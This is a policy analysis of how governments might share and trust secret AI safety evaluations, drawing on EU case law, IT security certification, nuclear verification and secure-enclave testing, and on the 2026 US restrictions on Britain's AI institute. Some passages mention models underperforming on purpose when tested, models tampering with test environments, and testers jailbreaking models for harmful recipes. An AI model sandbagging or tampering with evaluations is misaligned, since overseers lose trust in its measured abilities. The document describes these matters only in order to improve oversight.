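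The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2013 in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (case C-300/11). ZZ, a dual French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for years with his British wife and their children. After he travelled to Algeria, the British government refused to let him back in, on grounds of public security. He appealed to a special tribunal, which heard part of the evidence in secret. A security-cleared lawyer could argue for him but could not freely discuss the secret material with him. The tribunal ruled against him and gave its main reasons only in a closed judgment.

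The Court of Justice held that a government may keep evidence from the person concerned if disclosing it would harm state security. The government must prove to a judge that disclosure would do so, and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. But the person must always be told the essence of the grounds against him. The judge must also consider whether secret evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

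For an AI developer, the essence might be that a named version of its model completed a certain kind of attack. The Commission could perhaps disclose this without revealing the test tasks, but it could not simply cite an ally's secret assessment. Even if it disclosed the essence, a court might give the result little weight if the company could not challenge the method.

The comparison has limits. ZZ was a person facing exclusion from the country where his family lived, while an AI developer would be defending a product. His case also depended on the EU's rules on free movement, which expressly allow a government to withhold reasons to protect state security. The British tribunal had a system of security-cleared lawyers that the AI Office lacks. The EU's General Court, where a developer would normally bring its challenge, can rely on security material that one side has not seen, but only in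 narrow circumstances.

The *Kadi* judgment, which the Court of Justice gave six weeks after *ZZ*, is closer in one respect. The EU had frozen a man's assets because a United Nations committee had put him on a list of suspected terrorist supporters. The court held that the EU had to support at least one of the reasons for listing him with evidence. If the EU could not obtain that evidence from the committee, the judges would decide on the material they had. An AI Office that relied on an American report it could not show the court would face much the same difficulty.

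The office's safest course is to treat the secret report as a tip. The office can then test the model itself, show the company the results and defend them in court. This takes time and staff, and the office might not find what the NSA found. The Commission can also act on other grounds, for example if a developer has not done the risk assessment that the Act requires. In that case, it may not need to prove what the model can do.

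### What the United States and China exchange

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to rely on each other's tests. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) also reported a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from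 the talks included that agreement.

An incident channel requires less trust than an exchange of test results. If Beijing warned that an AI agent was attacking hospital networks in a particular way, American defenders could check their own systems for the same activity without having to believe anything else Beijing said. If Beijing instead reported that a new model had failed every hacking test, Washington would have to trust that the testers had tried hard and told the truth.

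China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies. Its members publish their own tests. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed recent models for seven kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, and found that no model had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. AISI and CAISI rarely publish such thresholds, so foreign officials might find them useful even if they doubt the results.

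Neither government appears to have publicly accepted the other's findings about a model. CAISI has reproduced scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai reported for their own models, but only to check its own setup. Chinese readers also have political reasons to doubt American assessments. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (September 2026) carried a Chinese magazine's translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and to coordinate a response with allies. The magazine's introduction said that American hawks use such "security threats" to lobby for the suppression of China. The introduction was the magazine's opinion of a private report and not Beijing's official response to CAISI.

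American testers can also check Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers can check American ones. Most leading Chinese models can be downloaded and run in American laboratories, but the companies that make the strongest American models keep them on their own servers and do not officially offer them in China. If the US government told Chinese officials that a new American model was safe, they would have little evidence beyond that assurance.

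## How have governments relied on each other's secret tests before?

Governments relied on tests they could not fully see long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Since the late 1990s, groups of governments have accepted each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapons secrets under a treaty since 1958. Britain and Norway have built a device that can confirm a property of a warhead without revealing its design. Engineers are now trying to use encryption and special chips to do much the same for AI tests.

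### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products. A manufacturer hires a laboratory to examine the product and its design documents. A national certification body, often part of a government's cybersecurity agency, supervises the work and issues a certificate if the product passes. Governments that have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a firewall maker does not have to pay for the same tests in every country. Some members accept certificates but issue none, which suits countries without their own laboratories.

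Members share the certificate and a report summarising the tests. The manufacturer's design documents and the laboratory's detailed findings normally stay with the people who did the work. A smaller European group, the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, has a similar agreement. An annex to its third version (SOG-IS, 2010) sets out what a certification report should contain. AI institutes have guidance on what to record during a test, but governments have not agreed what a report to a foreign partner must include.

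Since nobody abroad repeats the tests, the members check the organisations responsible for them. Laboratories must show that they are technically competent, and the national body oversees their work. A country that wants to start issuing certificates has to let experts from other members watch its certification body handle real evaluations. The members then review one another's certification bodies about every five years. An earlier version of the European agreement, SOG-IS (1999), also made recognition depend on professional work and on "agreed and publicly available" criteria. The NSA's benchmark for AI models could not meet the condition on public criteria because it is classified.

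Member governments may refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect their own classified information. In the 1999 European text, such a refusal covers "that application only", so the certificate remains valid for ordinary uses.

Officials wanted a second country to test equipment that protects EU secrets. The Council of the European Union's (2015) list of approved encryption products names a national evaluator and a "second-party evaluator" for each one. For example, the Swedish authority and the Dutch communications security agency both evaluated a product from the Swedish company Advenica before the Council approved it in December 2013.

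The members of the wider arrangement narrowed its coverage in 2014. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and a higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a safer product. At level 4, for example, evaluators look at some of the source code, which they need not do at level 2. The 2000 arrangement covered certificates up to level 4. The new one, which took effect in September 2014, generally stops at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The new arrangement also covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that members have agreed for one type of product.

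A deep examination depends more on the evaluator's skill and judgement, so a foreign government must take more on trust. An agreed profile reduces this problem because everyone knows what the laboratory had to test.

The European group continued to recognise higher-level certificates for a few kinds of product, but only from certification bodies that had qualified to issue them. For smart cards, BSI lists four qualified bodies at the start, those of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands. The European Union later based its own certification scheme on the group's agreement and procedures. AI institutes have ended up with a similar division of work, with the whole network testing safer subjects and AISI and CAISI working on the more sensitive ones.

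France and Germany have also agreed to recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, for which evaluators work to a set time limit. According to the *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, the participants plan to build trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence" through open discussion, and to bring their national methods closer together. They made the agreement while those methods still differed. This is encouraging for AI institutes, which also have to test quickly and use different methods.

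### A treaty between two nuclear powers

Britain and the United States exchange far more sensitive information under the Mutual Defence Agreement, which they signed on 3 July 1958. Under the original text, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), the two governments share classified information that they jointly decide is necessary for purposes such as defence planning, training and judging what potential enemies can do. Either government may also share information about atomic weapons that it decides the other needs to improve its own designs.

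Each government can still withhold information. Before sharing it, a government must apply the same test of benefit and risk as the Atomic Energy Act, and it may limit who on the other side sees the material. The agreement bars either country from transferring complete atomic weapons to the other.

The secrecy rules make this exchange possible. Each country must protect the other's material at least as strictly as the 1958 security arrangements required, and both must follow agreed classification policies. Neither may pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission, unless the other government has confirmed that the third country already has the same information. A British official who receives an American report therefore knows how to protect it, and American officials have some assurance that it will not reach France or Japan.

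Under Article IV of the agreement, the sender "does not warrant the accuracy or completeness" of the information it shares, and the receiving government is responsible for how it uses that information. Even after decades of cooperation, each country needs its own scientists to judge the other's findings. A ministry would likewise need testers like AISI's to judge a secret American AI result.

The agreement has lasted partly because both countries benefit from it. Both already had atomic weapons in 1958, so each had something to offer. The British Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the cooperation has significantly reduced Britain's costs while leaving it with a nuclear deterrent it can operate independently. The two governments settle disagreements by consulting each other, without a court or tribunal.

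The treaty also protects the exchange from sudden changes of policy. Under the 1958 text, a government could stop sharing information on its own only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year period, and it had to give a year's notice. In 2024 the two governments agreed to remove the expiry date from the parts that still had one. By contrast, American officials interrupted AISI's access to new models in September 2026 with a request to two companies.

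The 2024 amendment might also allow Britain and the United States to share AI test results that bear on a hostile state's nuclear abilities. *House Document 118-156* (2024), a letter from President Joe Biden to Congress, says the amendment clarifies that the exchange covers controlled unclassified information and export-controlled technical data as well as atomic secrets. The letter also mentions the two countries' work on reducing nuclear threats. Test results on hacking or biological weapons would need some other arrangement.

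### The information barrier

The 1958 agreement also let British and American scientists study together how inspectors might check that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The US Department of Energy (2017) described joint exercises that grew more realistic over time, and said the right to exchange classified information let the two countries study very sensitive questions in depth. Britain could not work this way with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping such a country acquire them. A Norwegian inspector therefore must not learn how a British warhead works.

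*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the two countries' solution, called an information barrier. The inspected country places an object in a sealed container and declares what radioactive material it holds. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and software compares them with the declared material. The device shows a green light if it finds enough of the material and a red light if not. It deletes the measurements immediately and reveals nothing else.

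The inspector sees only a light, so both countries have to trust the device. If the host built it alone, it could rig the light to turn green every time. If the inspectors built it, they could hide a memory chip inside and take the measurements home. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together and used standard electronic parts that either side could examine. An inspector could ask the host to replace a part and take the original away to check it for changes. Even after use, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

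The two countries tried the device in Norway in June 2009. To avoid leaking real secrets, they switched roles and used invented countries. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors used the device four times as the hosts took the bomb apart, and the light was green each time. They reported high confidence that the same object had gone through the whole process. But nobody checked the equipment the hosts supplied, although such a check would be vital in a real inspection.

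The inspectors also could not show that the object had ever been a bomb. A green light meant only that the declared material was in the container. The two countries called this the "initialization problem" and left it unsolved.

In 2010 Norway sent inspectors to a British nuclear weapons site for another exercise, in which the hosts had instructions to put secrecy first. The hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built and did not provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not tell whether someone might fool the detector, so they never worked out a suitable way to use it. A yes-or-no answer was of little use to them unless they knew something about the conditions in which the host would produce it.

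Later versions of the device could measure real plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that it checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed limit, without revealing the ratio. They tested it at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014, partly to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. They still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties in using it for real inspections.

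Researchers at King's College London who studied the exercises distinguished confidence, which comes from evidence, from trust, which is a belief about another party's intentions. Britain and Norway concluded that inspections must produce high confidence however much the two sides trust each other. A larger group of countries, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), later concluded in its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that information barriers and inspection procedures offer a path forward, though tough challenges remain.

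### How AI models differ

AI models change much faster than most products in these older schemes. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, and AISI found that two versions of Claude Mythos Preview performed differently. If an evaluation took a year, developers might replace the model before the certificate was issued. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to build, and that governments may not have that long to do the same for AI.

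In 1958 London and Washington agreed to exchange secrets that they largely controlled themselves. AI models belong to companies, so a treaty between the two governments would not by itself oblige Anthropic to hand one over. The Common Criteria are a better guide because they cover products that belong to private manufacturers. Manufacturers submit these products for testing partly because a certificate helps them sell to governments. AI developers also want government customers, so ministers could make an accepted test a condition of buying a model, though this would have less influence on companies that do not want public contracts.

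The lack of standard methods is a bigger obstacle. Britain and Norway could agree on a limit for the plutonium ratio because physicists know how to measure it and what it means. AI institutes have no such limit, and a government could not tell from another's pass result how hard the testers had tried.

It would also be used to answer a harder question, because Norway's inspectors wanted to confirm that a declared material was present, whereas an official reading an AI test often wants to know that a dangerous ability is absent. Plutonium gives off gamma rays regardless of the inspector's skill, but a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities, and some models may do worse on purpose when they are being tested. Both sides could fully trust the device and still get a falsely reassuring answer because the test was too weak.

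The initialization problem is easier to solve for AI models than for warheads. A tester can record a model's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. A government can later use the hash to check whether the company is offering exactly the model that was tested. The hash does not prove that the company submitted its most capable version.

### Sealed chips for secret tests

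Researchers have built something close to an information barrier for AI. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The developer puts in the model and the tester puts in the questions. Neither sees what the other supplied, but one or both can receive the results.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Google's models in an enclave. One side first rents a machine with an enclave. The chip then produces a signed list of fingerprints for the software running on it, and each side compares these with the software it expects. If they match, the developer and the tester encrypt their material and send it in. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code, and they shut it down afterwards.

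Approval is difficult if the code itself contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions can do calculations but cannot send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve the code without reading all of it.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with private questions on subjects including weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, encrypted the questions, which no model had processed before, and judged the answers. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had used the technology to protect both a company's advanced model and another organisation's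 private test.

The new trial went well beyond the 2024 trial involving AISI and Anthropic, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology data set. But it still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Britain and Norway had tried to avoid this kind of dependence by designing their device together.

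Both sides must also trust the chip makers, because nobody outside those companies can rebuild the lowest layers of the chips' software. A foreign government that suspected an American chip maker of helping American intelligence would not find the enclave's signature very convincing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips to act as a trusted third party between states. States would then have to trust whoever designed and inspected those devices.

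### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia, which makes the graphics chip. In their experience, the legal agreements and code reviews now cause more delay than the computing does. However, they used only one graphics chip and have not yet tried using many together, as the largest models require.

An earlier prototype was much slower. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. The enclave could not use a graphics chip, so they had to compress the model and run it on ordinary processors.

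| Measure | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip and was about 110 times slower. Most of the difference came from the type of processor, and the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. At that speed, a test with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens would take more than a year and a half. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that runs on graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing.

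In their design, the enclave publishes a signed record linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. A user can later check that a company is running the model that earned that score. Foreign governments could check the record without seeing the model or the questions, though they would still have to trust Amazon, which makes the secure hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. For large AI models, producing one is still very slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single result from a model with up to 13 billion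 parameters, while the largest models have over a trillion. At that rate, a test of 500 short questions would take about five days, and a hacking attempt in which the model acts 1,000 times would take more than ten days.

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the model's calculation. The company first commits to a record of every step, which it cannot change later. The checker then picks a random path from the answer back to the question and checks the arithmetic along it. In tests on models including Llama-2-7B, this exposed attempts to pass off one model's work as another's. But the guarantee covers only models that behave very differently, so a slightly altered version might pass. The method also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which a developer might refuse to allow.

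Other researchers are trying to make full proofs easier to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so many computers can work on it at once, and reports proofs of about seven kilobytes per layer for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training rather than testing. Its estimates extend to models with 13 billion parameters, but they are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data.

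### What a proof cannot settle

All of these methods can show, with varying certainty, that a particular model produced a particular result, but not that the test was any good. A foreign ministry would therefore still need to know the number of attempts and the computing budget, which testers could publish alongside the proof without revealing the questions.

Hiding too much can also make mistakes harder to find. If Singapore's testers had received only a signed total from an enclave in the 2024 joint mathematics test, they could have verified that the software ran as written but would not have seen that it was misreading answers. AVERI avoided this problem in the Google trial by keeping access to the model's answers. A government that wants to rely on such a test should ask for the same access.

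Tests of agents would be harder to seal, because an agent attempting a simulated attack needs software tools and a network of target computers. The testers would have to put all of these inside the enclave or open a connection that might leak data. Trask and colleagues suggest the enclave could also benefit cyber tests, because if a model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine could stop at once.

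For now, enclaves are most promising for governments that have private tests but little access to models. Singapore could not examine Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but later that year it ran secret questions on a Google model without showing them to Google. The same method could let an institute outside the Five Eyes test a stronger American model without receiving a copy of it. The developer would have to agree, and might also need a licence if the US government imposed another export order like the one in June.

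## Is the security orientation what narrowed cooperation?

In 2026, US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, barred foreigners from two Anthropic models for more than two weeks, and asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. These steps came after both institutes had taken their new names, but that does not prove that the turn to security caused them. AI models also became much better at hacking that spring, and AISI had no legal right to see any model. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, its agencies were competing to control AI testing, and it wanted American companies to dominate world markets.

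"Security orientation" can also mean two things. An institute can concentrate on security risks, as Kyle and Lutnick said theirs would in 2025, or security officials can take control of its work, as they did with much of CAISI's in 2026.

### Did the narrowing begin in 2025?

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety in 2025 to align with American priorities. As evidence, it cites both governments' refusal to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit and the later renaming of both countries' AI institutes.

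If the new priorities had been enough to restrict cooperation, both institutes should have become more closed from that year on. Some cooperation did shrink that year. The two institutes stopped publishing joint measurements of unreleased American models' capabilities, and the United States missed both of the network's exercises. But the first exercise's results came out in February, before either institute changed its name. Trump's taking office three weeks earlier fits the timing better, though work on the exercise may have begun before then.

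Other cooperation continued. The two institutes spent months in 2025 testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and CAISI published its first reports on Chinese models. The severe restrictions came a year after Lutnick's statement.

Britain is evidence against blaming the new priorities alone. AISI moved closer to the intelligence services, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Yet seven months later, AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Star described AISI's testers bombarding a model with automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. The Times agreed not to name the model.

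Britain also had more to gain from openness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls AISI the anchor of Britain's leading role in international discussions of AI governance, and the institute would struggle in that role if it published nothing. The British case shows that a security institute can stay open, but the United States may have had less reason to want one to.

### The jump in hacking ability

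Models improved at hacking quickly. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites figures published that March by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half the steps, for about £65 per attempt. In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's whole simulated attack in some attempts. It also found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

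The restrictions closely followed this jump and dealt mainly with hacking, as they should have if the jump was the cause. Executive Order 14409 came within two months of AISI's report, and its classified test covers only cyber capabilities. In Sy and Hudgins's PBS report on the June export order, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said that the administration had mostly left the industry alone until Mythos "changed all of those conversations".

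If the information caused the secrecy, other governments that had it should also have become more secretive. Britain had tested the model itself and published the results. It is a fair comparison for publishing but a poor one for access, because few of the strongest models are British, so its government had little access to withhold. No other allied government controls access to models like Mythos, so nobody can say whether one would have done what Washington did.

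Countries without such models wanted more cooperation. Kendall said AISI's findings had made many governments keen to work with it, and *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that Germany moved to set up its own institute and demanded access to Mythos.

The jump in capability also does not explain who got access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to AISI, which had tested its predecessor. The jump does not explain the reversal in October either, since models were more capable then than in June. It probably explains why the administration acted in 2026 and not in 2025, but not why it treated an allied tester as a risk. Nobody knows what President Biden's officials would have done with a model this capable, since the ones they tested jointly with Britain were much weaker.

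### Was it about Anthropic?

Gizmodo recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and several lawsuits followed. According to Ramkumar, many people were asking in June whether the export order was about Anthropic or about all the most advanced American models.

If the dispute was the cause, OpenAI should have been free to share its models as before.

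| US action or test in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on releases in June | Binding order covering every foreigner | Request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners |
| Reported approval of partner lists in July | Yes, for Project Glasswing | Yes, for Daybreak |
| AISI's testing before the launches of early September | Did not get Mythos 5.1 | Tested GPT-6 Astra |
| Request to let US agencies test first | Yes | Yes |

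OpenAI was also affected. On 22 September, Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that US officials wanted to review both companies' models before international partners received them.

Whenever officials treated the two companies differently, however, they were harsher on Anthropic. The dispute may be one reason. Another is that Amazon had warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and no similar warning about GPT-5.6 has become public. Anthropic's models may also have seemed more dangerous, since Mythos Preview had clearly beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's test of browser attacks. The dispute therefore cannot explain the whole policy, though it may have made officials quicker to use a legal order against Anthropic.

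### The fight over who tests models

In May 2026, the administration was divided over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes a person who called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce Department officials and national-security aides. The Next Web also describes a third group, aides who thought that any regulation would slow American companies down.

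The National Cyber Director's office proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. These officials were defending their own department, but they had foreseen the damage to foreign trust.

CAISI was badly placed to win. In April, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Accounts of the reason differ:

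- Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked him for being willing to serve.
- MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, says the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. He had also worked for OpenAI.

The second account links the fight over testing to the dispute with Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official who succeeded Burns, announced his resignation about three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was to take over temporarily. CAISI had three heads in a few months, while officials were deciding how to test the most capable models yet.

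CAISI lost influence even while its technical work went on, as would be expected if this contest caused the narrowing. In May, it signed testing agreements with three more companies. In June, its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off, but Transformer found that their results had little effect on the decision.

The two versions of the executive order give a clearer comparison. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, saying he worried it could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reports that this draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order he signed twelve days later gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and did not mention CAISI. Both versions dealt with security, so the subject of the tests did not determine who would run them. Within a week of the signing, news broke that officials had told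 CAISI to stop publishing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle national-security work on AI.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was involved in several of the restrictions. He was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, and his office took part in the request about GPT-5.6 and made the request that affected AISI. But Lutnick signed the June export order, although his own department had argued for civilian testing. The security officials were not united either. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Bessent had passed on Amazon's warning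 about Fable 5, and then he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed for the models' return.

Policy did not always become more closed when intelligence officials were in charge. On 4 October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). A week later, The Telegraph reported that AISI had regained access. Clayton may have had nothing to do with the reversal, but its timing makes it hard to argue that intelligence officials always shut allies out.

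### Trade and standards

Lutnick told CAISI in 2025 to resist foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards. A government pursuing those aims would publicise the faults of Chinese models and say less about those of American ones, and CAISI's publications fit this pattern. Such a government would also want American companies to sell as much as possible abroad, yet the June order made Anthropic switch off a product that customers around the world were paying for.

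Within days, Lutnick was leading meetings alongside the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models, according to Axios. That fits the commercial aim much better than his order did. The Surrey researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, warn that unexplained restrictions give allies a reason to build rival systems. They compare this with satellite navigation, where the possibility of Washington denying the GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. Trade policy therefore explains CAISI's choice of reports better than it explains the limits on access.

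A dislike of foreign oversight may explain the September request better than trade does. An American official said the request was made partly "because they're American companies". The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. On Mythos 5.1, TNW quotes Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, who suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". No official was reported as citing British rules on speech as a reason.

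### AISI's lack of legal power

In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Martha Dacombe (2026) describes AISI's early access as a system of patronage that depends on American companies and, British officials suspect, on the US government. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent safety tests mandatory.

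AISI had no such power in 2024 either, when it tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before launch, so the lack of it cannot explain why access became worse in 2026. But it does explain why a request alone from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's work.

A British law would have helped more in September than in June. In September, the companies were free to refuse the White House, and a legal duty to Britain would have given them a reason to refuse. In June, such a law would have forced Anthropic to break either British or American law.

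eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* says Kyle's promised AI bill would have made AISI an arm's-length government body, but the institute still has no power to compel companies. Narayan told Reuters in mid-2026 that the institute saw almost every leading model before launch, and that he would consider regulation if it became a better way to keep that access.

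The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to negotiate for access. TNW reports that it began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not get Mythos 5.1. The EU's new legal powers belong to the AI Office, so ENISA's case doesn't show how well those powers work.

### McBride and Brundage

Outside analysts were divided over the news about Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride, director of science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that light, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He concluded that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

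McBride told PoliticsHome that Britain can accept some dependence but needs leverage, and should build critical technologies that others rely on. He also co-wrote a report for the Tony Blair Institute arguing that no country can be fully sovereign in AI.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, leaving AISI out is also a loss for Americans, because the stronger of the two institutes no longer looks for faults before launch. CAISI had only about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer. AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star.

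McBride and Brundage were mostly answering different questions, so a person could agree with both. McBride was predicting what Washington would do, while Brundage was judging how the exclusion would affect safety. They would disagree about whether Britain should fight to keep its early access or put its effort elsewhere, which depends partly on whether Washington values AISI's work enough to let it continue.

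TNW suggested watching whether Anthropic's next major model reached AISI before release. Within two weeks, Kelly counted Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted. This supported McBride's claim that September was only the start, but the White House withdrew its request in October, which weakens the claim. The withdrawal does not weaken his warning about relying on AISI for more than two years, because Britain regained access through lobbying, and this or a later administration could make the same request again.

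Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of using commercial contracts. A guarantee would meet Brundage's concern, and by McBride's reasoning Britain would need to offer something in return. AISI's skill at finding faults may be part of that offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute could be an honest broker on technical questions, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. Several other national institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

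### The case that security helped

Some cooperation may have survived because of the turn to security. Early in Trump's second term, people expected the US institute to drop safety for faster AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Instead, it kept testing and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new government's priorities. Fall defended its work as essential to understanding AI's "national security implications". Republican support also grew. Representative Jay Obernolte of California wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, and in June 2026 a House committee considered a bill that would do so and raise its funding to $20 million.

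It is impossible to know whether Lutnick would have closed an institute that still had "safety" in its name. If he would have, AISI still has a partner for its work on safeguards and on Kimi K3 because of the new security focus. But a surviving institute is less useful to other governments when it cannot publish what it learns about American models.

Security agencies also have knowledge that civilian testers lack. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) argues that intelligence agencies should help assess models because they understand hacking so well. He does not want them to run the whole process, since the NSA lacks expertise in areas such as biological and chemical risks. Britain's arrangement is close to this. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, but publishes results under its own name.

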